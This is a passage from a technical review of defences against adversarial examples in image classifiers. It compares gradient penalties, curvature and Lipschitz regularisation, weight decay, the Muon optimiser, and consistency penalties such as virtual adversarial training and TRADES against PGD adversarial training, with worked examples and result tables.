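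*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the gradient penalty that corresponds to the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. If half the loss comes from the clean image and half from the FGSM image, the total is approximately the clean loss plus $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$.

### Differentiating through a gradient

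The penalty contains a derivative, and the weight update needs the derivative of that derivative. The method for computing it is called double backpropagation:

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass to the input computes $g$, and the program keeps a record of the operations.
3. The program adds $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$ to the loss.
4. Another backward pass runs through all of these operations, including the first backward pass, and gives the weight gradient of the total.

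For the maximum norm, the result is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)+M\delta,\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

where $\delta$ is the FGSM perturbation and the matrix $M$ holds the mixed second derivatives, which describe how the gradient for each weight changes with each input value. FGSM training uses $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, and the first-order expansion of that gradient around $x$ is the same expression. The two updates therefore differ only by terms of order $\varepsilon^2$.

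The logistic regression example from earlier, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $x=(1,1)$, shows how quickly those terms grow:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss plus gradient penalty | 0.394 | 0.717 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.403 | 0.974 |
| Weight gradient with the penalty | (−0.301, −0.355) | (−0.429, −0.698) |
| Weight gradient with FGSM training | (−0.299, −0.365) | (−0.311, −0.934) |

Double backpropagation takes less compute than a multi-step search but more than FGSM. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count the equivalent of five passes through the network per update, compared with two for ordinary training, four for FGSM training and eight for three-step PGD training.

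### When the approximation fails

If the loss is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives the exact loss at the perturbed image as

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=L(\theta,x,y)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, taken at some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. The penalty leaves out the last term. If the curvature is at most $\beta$ in every direction, that term is at most $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$, so it grows with the curvature and with the square of the budget. In the table, a budget five times as large makes the error in the loss about 28 times as large.

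Even if the network is linear, the cross-entropy loss is curved. Suppose the correct class in a two-class linear network leads by 2 logits, and an attacker can reduce the lead by 3. The worst-case loss is 1.31, but the first-order estimate is 0.48. Doubling all the logits changes no decision, but the lead becomes 4 and the attacker can reduce it by 6. The worst-case loss rises to 2.13, while the estimate falls to 0.13 because the loss is almost flat where the network is confident. Training with the gradient penalty can therefore lower its objective by making the network more confident without moving the decision boundary, whereas the same change would raise the loss in adversarial training. This is a mild form of gradient masking, so a network trained with the penalty needs testing with attacks that still work when the loss gradient is tiny.

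Kinks cause a different problem, because the slope can change abruptly a short distance from the clean image. Suppose the loss in one direction rises by $100\max(0,\,\delta-0.005)$. The gradient at $\delta=0$ is zero, so the penalty is zero too, but at $\delta=4/255$ the loss has risen by 1.07. A PGD search with a random start could find this perturbation, but no method that uses only the gradient at the clean image can.

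### From better generalisation to robustness

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991, long before research on adversarial examples in deep networks, to improve accuracy on new data. They reasoned that a network's output should not change much when its input changes slightly.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried the idea as a defence by adding $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$ to the cross-entropy loss. Because the norm is squared, this penalty is stronger than the first-order formula's on images where the loss is steep, and weaker where it is flat. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and letters in various typefaces (notMNIST), and compared them with networks trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

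When the adversarial examples came from other networks, the gradient penalty generally did better than adversarial training at budgets above 0.3 and sometimes slightly worse at smaller ones. But Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that their networks seemed vulnerable to direct attacks. They had chosen $\lambda$ using FGSM examples made on other networks, so their main comparison favours the penalty and gives little evidence about robustness to an attacker who has the weights. On SVHN, the network most robust to direct attacks used both the penalty and adversarial training.

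Simon-Gabriel and colleagues experimentally compared gradient penalties with adversarial training, which the first-order formula links. They note that a 2015 paper by Lyu, Huang and Liang had connected the two but had not compared them in experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD, at many strengths. Plotted against strength, the curves for each penalty and the matching one-step attack nearly coincided. All the methods, including PGD, gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability.

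The test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The theory predicts agreement at such a small budget, so the result is little evidence about larger ones. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that penalising $\|g\|_1$ and penalising $\|g\|_2$ gave almost identical networks after rescaling. Maini and colleagues, who used larger budgets, found that protection carried over poorly from one norm to another.

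Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for many standard architectures before training, the effect of a perturbation grows as $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that it grows in proportion to $n$, but networks usually start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, which reduces the growth to $\sqrt n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the same growth after training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side, though strong PGD training eventually removed it. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training. A penalty that works well on the training set may therefore give less protection on new images.

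*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a small-budget theorem about the trained classifier rather than a single update. It covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and an objective close to adversarial training. The two objectives are identical for the absolute-error loss but only similar for cross-entropy. As the dataset and the network grow, and the budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. This is the gradient of the network's output, not of the loss. The result shows that adversarial training with a vanishing budget selects for small gradients, but it doesn't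 cover a fixed budget such as 8/255.

### Penalising the remainder

If curvature makes the first-order formula fail, training can penalise curvature as well. Comparing the input gradients at $x$ and $x+hz$ for a small $h$ measures the curvature in a direction $z$ without computing all of $H$. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) analysed how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss, then introduced CURE, a regulariser that encourages small curvature. The paper reports performance "comparable to adversarial training", but this claim predates AutoAttack by more than a year, so it needs some caution.

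The paper describes its finding as somewhat surprising, because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, and CURE makes networks more linear. The two ideas are compatible. A steep linear function is easy to attack, but a curved function can also be vulnerable, because it can be flat at the image and steep a short distance away.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises both the slope and the departure from linearity. Its local linearity regulariser (LLR) starts from the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

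$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)-\delta^\top g\big|$$

By the triangle inequality, no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top g|+\gamma$. The training loss is therefore

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\gamma+\mu\,|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top g|$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the perturbation that gives the largest error, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are adjustable. In the logistic regression example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\gamma$ is 0.257 and the slope term is 0.403. Together they equal the true rise in the loss, 0.661, because the perturbation with the largest linearity error is also the most damaging one. In a deep network the two can differ.

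LLR still needs an inner search by gradient steps to find $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$, though the paper reports that this takes far fewer steps than adversarial training. The guarantee is also weaker in practice, because an incomplete search underestimates $\gamma$, just as PGD underestimates the worst-case loss.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to the plain gradient penalty, with no curvature term and no search. They used a Swin Transformer, an image network that relies mainly on attention layers instead of convolutions. Starting from a network that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way, they trained for another 100 epochs on clean images with the loss

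$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|g\|_1$$

Here $\varepsilon=4/255$, and $s=0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of the pixels before they enter the network. The penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, so in first-order terms this is training with a budget of 6/255, not 4/255. They compared the result under AutoAttack with a network trained by three-step PGD at 4/255, following what was then the most robust published recipe for ImageNet:

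| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grew from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest, as expected of a first-order method. It might have been larger at the two smaller budgets if the adversarial training had used those budgets too. The gap stayed below ten points under a 100-step PGD attack at budgets up to 32/255.

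An update with the penalty took 1.85 seconds, which is 63% of the 2.94 seconds for PGD training (rounded to 60% in the abstract). An ordinary training update took 0.75 seconds. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

The robustness appears to be real. Doubling the iterations of every AutoAttack search except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. Adversarial examples made against the PGD-trained network were also less effective than a direct attack, leaving accuracy at 63.59% instead of 54%. If the network's own gradients were misleading attacks, the transferred examples would probably have lowered accuracy further.

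Measurements suggest that the remaining gap arises because adversarial training flattens the loss over a larger region around each image than the penalty does. At the clean images, the two robust networks have the same average gradient length and almost the same curvature. Along the path to an adversarial example, however, the gradient and the curvature grow faster in the network trained with the penalty.

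The PGD-trained network's gradients are also sparser than those of the penalty-trained network, mainly because their values in the green channel are very small. Lunk and colleagues explain sparse gradients in adversarially trained networks by an implicit penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If that were the whole explanation, the network trained on exactly that penalty should have gradients at least as sparse. The discrepancy is unexplained, but it doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers only two-layer networks.

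Robust networks have small input gradients that also concentrate on the edges of objects, and both properties help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network so that the gradient of a likely class's logit would line up with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for ordinary training.

The evidence outside ImageNet is weaker. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy, against 42.05% for adversarial training, though it gave clean accuracy eight points higher. But 42.05% is a low baseline, since Pang and colleagues got 48.51% from ordinary PGD training in 2020. The ImageNet result also seems not to have been independently replicated.

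### Features of the wrong classes

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, argue that the usual penalty on the loss gradient discourages non-robust features tied to the image's own label but leaves in place those tied to other classes. They call a feature non-robust if its contribution to the prediction varies a lot between inputs, or stays steady only under particular conditions. The limitation they describe is unrelated to curvature.

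The formula for the cross-entropy gradient makes this more concrete. If $f_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability, then

$$g=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(\nabla_x f_j-\nabla_x f_y)$$

A wrong class with a probability of 0.001 adds almost nothing to $g$ unless its logit changes extremely fast with the input, but an attacker may be able to raise that logit a lot within the allowed perturbation.

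Yang and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of $\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which they interpret as the logarithm of the probability density that the network assigns to the input, whatever its label. This penalty stays active on confidently classified images, where $g$ nearly vanishes. But the gradient is $\sum_j p_j\nabla_x f_j$, which also weights each class by its probability, so the penalty still barely constrains the logits of unlikely classes. Adding the same function to every logit also changes the penalty, although it affects no decision. The proposal may still reduce reliance on irrelevant parts of an image, one of its main aims, but the argument for adversarial robustness is less convincing.

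In the ImageNet experiment, the gradient penalty scored 4.5 points below adversarial training under AutoAttack. That gap includes the effect of everything the penalty misses, such as curvature and steep logits of unlikely classes. AutoAttack should exploit those logits because it targets nine wrong classes in turn, so missing them can account for at most 4.5 points there.

### Why the activation function matters

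Earlier gradient penalties had not been competitive on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that ReLU was the reason. Swin Transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its graph looks like a ReLU with the corner rounded off. SiLU, also known as Swish, uses the logistic function $\sigma(z)$ in place of the normal probability.

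To test the idea, they took a trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. They fine-tuned each version for three epochs to restore its accuracy, and then trained it for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step PGD. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD, clean | PGD, robust |
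|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU gained one point with PGD training and 23 points with the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the input gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent on its norm is not guaranteed to work. The gradient depends on which units are active, and that set changes abruptly. Double backpropagation differentiates as if the set were fixed, so the update doesn't account for how the gradient will change when a unit switches on or off. With a smooth activation, each unit's slope changes gradually, and the update accounts for that change.

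This doesn't conflict with the good results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose networks used ReLUs, because they tested a much smaller budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that even smooth networks failed at the required penalty strength unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, which may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

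Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the structure of ReLU networks without smoothing the ReLU. For a layer's input vector $z$, they write the ReLU as $z-v(v^\top z)$, where $v$ is a unit vector along the negative part of $z$. Carrying each layer's $v$ back through the weight matrices gives at most one direction in the input space per hidden layer. Training then penalises the network's response along those directions, using extra forward passes and no input derivatives.

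The directions seem to be the important ones. Removing them from adversarial perturbations on MNIST cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The trained networks matched three-step PGD training for Euclidean budgets up to 2% of the image's length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. They did worse than PGD training at larger budgets, because larger perturbations switch units on and off and the directions no longer describe the network. The method is therefore still limited by a local approximation, even though it avoids input derivatives. Johnson and Rim make no claims beyond MNIST.

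A recent study of adversarial training found that the smoothest activation is not the best, even if a corner is bad for the penalty. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used activations with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$ that sets how sharply they bend. One is $z\,\sigma(\alpha z)$, whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/2$. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, for two architectures and three methods of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the best version reached 54.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU, which has an infinitely sharp corner, 51.69% for GELU and 48.08% for Swish.

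Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the pattern across many settings is more reliable than any single result. Swish did worse than ReLU in their experiments but better in the ResNet-50 table above, so the effect of smoothness on adversarial training probably depends on the dataset and the recipe. Their explanation is based on second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, measured in networks trained without adversarial examples, whereas the error in the gradient penalty depends on second derivatives with respect to the input.

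They did not test gradient penalties, for which the best range may well be lower. The penalty worked on ImageNet with GELU and Swish, whose second derivatives peak at only 0.8 and 0.5. It failed with the ReLU, and raising $\alpha$ brings the activation closer to the ReLU by confining the change of slope to a narrower interval.

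## Can limits on the weights replace the adversarial step?

A gradient penalty limits the slope of the loss only at the training images, so the loss can still be steep a short distance away. A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant applies everywhere, including at images outside the training set. If the constant is small enough and the correct class outscores the others by enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the decision, so there is no need to search for one during training. This works for small Euclidean perturbations in networks built for the purpose. In ordinary networks the provable limits are usually too loose to be useful, and keeping the weights small does not solve this problem.

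### From the weights to a certified radius

The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and it equals the largest singular value. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is one. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in two lines. If the first function stretches a difference by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, together they stretch it by at most 6. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$, this gives

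$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;L\,\|\delta\|_2,\qquad L=\prod_{\ell=1}^{n}\|W_\ell\|_2$$

A residual block, which adds its input to its output, contributes a factor of one plus the constant of the layers inside it.

Suppose the correct class leads every other class by at least $m$ logits. The lead over any one class is the inner product of the logits with a vector containing a 1, a $-1$ and zeros, whose length is $\sqrt2$. A perturbation can therefore reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$, and the decision cannot change while

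$$\|\delta\|_2\;<\;r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The number $r$ is the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, points out that computing $r$ takes a single forward pass once $L$ is known. Multiplying all the logits by 100, which can defeat a gradient attack, multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 100 and leaves $r$ unchanged. For maximum-norm perturbations of $d$ input values, the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

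The product of spectral norms can be a very poor estimate of the true constant. Take a network with two inputs and two logits. Its odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and its even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers cancels out, so with an even number of layers the network passes positive inputs through unchanged and has a true constant of 1. For the input $(3,1)$ the lead is 2, and the nearest tie is at $(2,2)$, a distance of 1.41. But every layer has a spectral norm of 2:

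| Layers | True constant | Product bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.0014 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000013 |

The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Here the opposite is true, and the error doubles with every layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls such estimates "overly pessimistic".

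### Controlling each layer

A spectral-norm penalty adds a multiple of $\sum_\ell\|W_\ell\|_2^2$ to the training loss. Power iteration estimates each norm with little compute by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W_\ell$ and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that $W_\ell$ stretches most. The penalty shrinks the matrix only in that direction, and it lowers the product of the norms but does not set its value in advance.

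Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its estimated spectral norm every time the network runs, so the product of the norms is about one. Normalising a given network does not make it more robust. In the ten-layer example, it halves every matrix and so divides the logits by 1,024. The bound falls from 1,024 to 1, but the lead also falls, from 2 to 0.002, so the certified radius is still 0.0014. Any benefit has to come from training with the normalisation in place, which has to produce a wide lead using matrices that do not stretch their inputs.

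The lead disappears in that example because each normalised layer keeps lengths in one direction and cuts them to a quarter in the other. A square orthogonal matrix also has constant one, but it preserves all lengths. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform takes any matrix $B$ with $B^\top=-B$ and returns $(I+\tfrac12B)(I-\tfrac12B)^{-1}$, which is always orthogonal. The optimiser can therefore change $B$ freely, but the transform cannot produce reflections. Björck's method starts from an ordinary matrix and, in its simplest form, repeatedly replaces $W$ with $\tfrac32W-\tfrac12WW^\top W$. This pushes the singular values towards one, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

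Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, optimise directly over orthogonal matrices. Their network replaces convolutions with spatial shifts, which move features between positions without stretching them, and uses a variant of the absolute value as its activation. They scaled it to between one and two billion parameters. Orthogonal layers may not be the best option, however. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranked several constructions by average accuracy, and one called Sandwich came first, with a mean rank of 2.0 compared with 3.4 for orthogonal layers.

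### Checking random neighbours

Khan and colleagues leave the architecture alone and penalise stretching wherever they find it. For each training image $x$ they draw a neighbour $x'$ by adding Gaussian noise, and add

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2^2-L^2\|x-x'\|_2^2\right)$$

to the loss, where $\phi$ is the part of the network before the final classifier. This costs one extra forward pass per minibatch. If $\phi$ really had constant $L$, and the final classifier tolerated any change up to $s$ in its own input, the whole model would tolerate any change up to $s/L$. A smaller $L$ does not automatically help, because it also pulls the classes closer together and reduces $s$.

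In practice, with $L=0.032$, $\phi$ violated the constraint on 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-10 cut violations from 100% to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 30.7%.

Even a low violation rate would prove little, because random noise seldom points in the worst direction. For example, a function of a CIFAR-10 image could have a Lipschitz constant of 1 but respond to only one of the 3,072 directions. A random perturbation would typically change its output by 0.018 times the perturbation's length. The function would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.032 on about 92% of random pairs, but an attacker who follows the gradient would find the sensitive direction immediately.

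The best results came from a final classifier that compares each image with one stored prototype per class. Combined with the constraint, it kept 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 0.2, while every network without the constraint fell to almost zero. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% at the larger budget of 0.3. The architectures differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, and Khan and colleagues trained no adversarial baseline of their own. On CIFAR-10, the constraint did not change the average perturbation that a Euclidean attack needed to fool the prototype classifier. For networks with an ordinary linear output layer, Khan and colleagues report gains at small budgets on CIFAR-10 in their results section, but say in their discussion that there were none.

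Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake that others could easily repeat. In early experiments, their attack maximised the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. Including the penalty weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

### Why weight decay is not enough

In a linear model, the norm of the weights is the Lipschitz constant, so weight decay penalises nearly the right quantity. Some of this connection survives with one hidden layer. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, study networks of the form $f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\max(0,u_j^\top x)$. Multiplying $\alpha_j$ by a positive number and dividing $u_j$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so weight decay favours the cheapest split, where $|\alpha_j|=\|u_j\|_2$. At that split,

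$$\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\right)=\sum_j|\alpha_j|\,\|u_j\|_2$$

and the right-hand side is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It can be a loose one. If each of 100 hidden units passes on a different coordinate with weight one, the bound is 100 but the true constant is 10. Yin and Lesage-Landry therefore penalise a tighter bound, and on some regression datasets their networks were both more accurate and more robust to PGD.

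Depth weakens the connection because weight decay adds up the layers' squared weights, while the factors by which the layers stretch a vector multiply. If the squared weights sum to 40, a single layer can stretch a vector by at most $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Ten layers whose squared weights sum to 4 each have the same total penalty, but each layer can have a spectral norm of 2, and the network then stretches a vector by $2^{10}=1{,}024$ if the layers' most-stretched directions line up.

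Weight decay also gives the same penalty to matrices that stretch their inputs by very different amounts. The 512-by-512 identity matrix has squared weights that sum to 512, and it leaves the length of every input unchanged. Another matrix with the same sum but only one non-zero singular value can stretch an input by a factor of 22.6. A spectral-norm penalty is much larger for the second matrix, but weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, useful or not. In networks with batch normalisation, weight decay may not limit sensitivity at all, because dividing a layer's weights by 10 has almost no effect if the next operation rescales the layer's output.

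The direct evidence is weaker than the argument. Khan and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 for all their networks, and those without the Lipschitz penalty still collapsed on MNIST. This only shows that a small, ordinary amount of decay is not enough. Much stronger decay helped in the 2018 experiment on 3s and 7s, but many FGSM images still fooled the model, even though it was linear and weight decay should work best on linear models.

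### An optimiser that limits spectral norms

Weight decay does put a ceiling on the spectral norms if the optimiser also limits the size of each update. Muon is an optimiser that takes the accumulated gradient of a weight matrix and replaces it with a matrix $U$ that has the same singular directions but singular values close to one, using the same iteration as Björck's method. The update is

$$W\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta U$$

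where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Decay lowers the spectral norm by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, and $U$ adds at most about $\eta$. These effects balance at $1/\lambda$, so the norm can never exceed the larger of its starting value and roughly $1/\lambda$.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound. With the paper's weight decay of 0.0005, the bound is about 2,200 per layer, but the largest measured norms were between 1 and 55. For a plain network of 18 layers, multiplying the per-layer bounds gives a constant of around $10^{60}$ and a certified radius of practically zero. The paper presents the result as a statement about stable training, not as a usable certificate.

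Their experiments combine each optimiser with adversarial training, using a ten-step search. After training on CIFAR-10 against maximum-norm perturbations of 8/255, the best checkpoints had these robust accuracies:

| Network | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% | 43.86% | 39.64% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.11% | 46.71% | 42.47% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.12% | 46.58% | 42.59% |
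| ViT-B | 30.97% | 30.36% | 12.12% |
| ViT-L | 34.26% | 31.79% | 12.85% |

AdamW is a popular optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, and the ViT networks are transformers. Muon did best on the two wide convolutional networks and SGD on the other three. SGD also beat Muon on ImageNet, with 22.2% against 19.0% on 2,000 test images. One question about the comparison remains, because the paper gives exactly the same WideResNet-34-10 figures for its default attack, a version of PGD, and for AutoAttack, which would normally find more errors.

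A second set of runs gives better evidence about weight limits. Yan and colleagues trained against both maximum-norm and sum-of-absolute-values perturbations and tracked the spectral norms. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest norms of the three optimisers but also the least robust network, with 36.5% accuracy against the worst of the attacks, compared with 39.3% for Muon and 40.4% for SGD. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance of the singular values matters more than their size. The ratio of the largest to the smallest was about 5 with SGD and Muon and about 50 with AdamW. This is only a correlation across three optimisers, and AdamW's network was also much less accurate on clean images. All the networks trained on adversarial examples, so the study tests Muon alongside the adversarial step, not as a replacement for it.

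### Certified accuracy against accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack, with the same norm and budget, the first model must be more robust on that test set. If it is lower, either model could be more robust, because a stronger attack might lower the second model's accuracy and a tighter bound might raise the first model's certified accuracy.

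Certified models have beaten adversarially trained ones in a few cases. The best MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a higher verified accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues had under attack. Khan and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which Voráček and Hein's prototype classifier had a certified accuracy of 40.5%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 9.8% accuracy under attack. Voráček and Hein measured perturbations by a perceptual distance instead of a norm. But neither guarantee came from multiplying the spectral norms of a deep network's layers.

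Published figures for Lipschitz networks rarely allow such a direct comparison. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually certify Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, and the first three are smaller than the radius of 0.5 common in adversarial training. At 0.5, the best network that Yan and colleagues trained on Euclidean perturbations kept 70.1% accuracy under attack, with 91.1% on clean images. A certified accuracy at 36/255, or about 0.14, covers only much smaller perturbations, which are easier to withstand.

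Maximum-norm budgets are even harder for these networks. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every maximum-norm perturbation of 8/255. Even with a Lipschitz constant of one, that radius requires a lead of 2.46 logits, compared with 0.71 for a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. This is progress among certified models, but it does not show how close they are to adversarially trained ones. Randomised smoothing also gives a Euclidean certificate, which holds with high probability and requires no limit on the weights. It is slow because it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each image.

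## What does a consistency penalty add to adversarial training?

A consistency penalty uses adversarial examples, whereas most of the regularisers in the last two sections try to make them unnecessary. It measures how much the network's output changes when an example is perturbed, and adds that change to the loss. This lets the person training the network choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, and in published comparisons it has raised robust accuracy by a few points. However, one such penalty that seemed to work on ImageNet had mostly made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

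Let $p(x)$ be the network's class probabilities for input $x$. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

### Virtual adversarial training

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) aims to improve accuracy on clean images, especially when only a few have labels. The method searches for the perturbation $r$ of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ that changes the prediction most, then penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r))$. The clean prediction $\hat p(x)$, which is held fixed during the weight update, replaces the label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images.

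A single gradient step from the original image can't find $r$, because the divergence has its minimum at $r=0$ and its gradient there is zero. Near $r=0$, the divergence is about $\frac12 r^\top Hr$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, and the worst perturbation points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. To approximate this direction, the program draws a random unit vector $d$, computes the gradient at $r=10^{-6}d$, and rescales that gradient to length $\varepsilon$. The gradient is nearly proportional to $Hd$, so this is one round of power iteration. Miyato and colleagues gained little from further rounds. An update takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one.

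The search matters because random perturbations mostly miss the sensitive direction. The Lipschitz penalty of Khan and colleagues has the same weakness. On MNIST, the test error was 1.11% without the penalty, 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with virtual adversarial ones. Labelled adversarial training with a Euclidean budget gave 0.71%. The difference between random and virtual adversarial perturbations was larger when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87% respectively. These are all errors on clean images, so they do not measure how well the networks resist attack.

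### TRADES: splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) used a similar penalty for robustness in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the clean error plus the boundary error, the share of correctly classified examples within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues later interpreted this split as a perimeter. Both terms count mistakes, so neither has a useful gradient, and Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smoother upper bound.

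Take two classes, a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the decision, and the hinge loss $\phi(m)=\max(0,1-m)$. For the clean error the bound is the ordinary loss $\phi(y f(x))$. If an example contributes to the boundary error, some allowed $x'$ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so $f(x)f(x')\le0$ and $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)\ge1$ for any positive $\lambda$. The average of

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)$$

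is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. It contains no label, because the network's own answer is the right one on every example that the boundary error counts.

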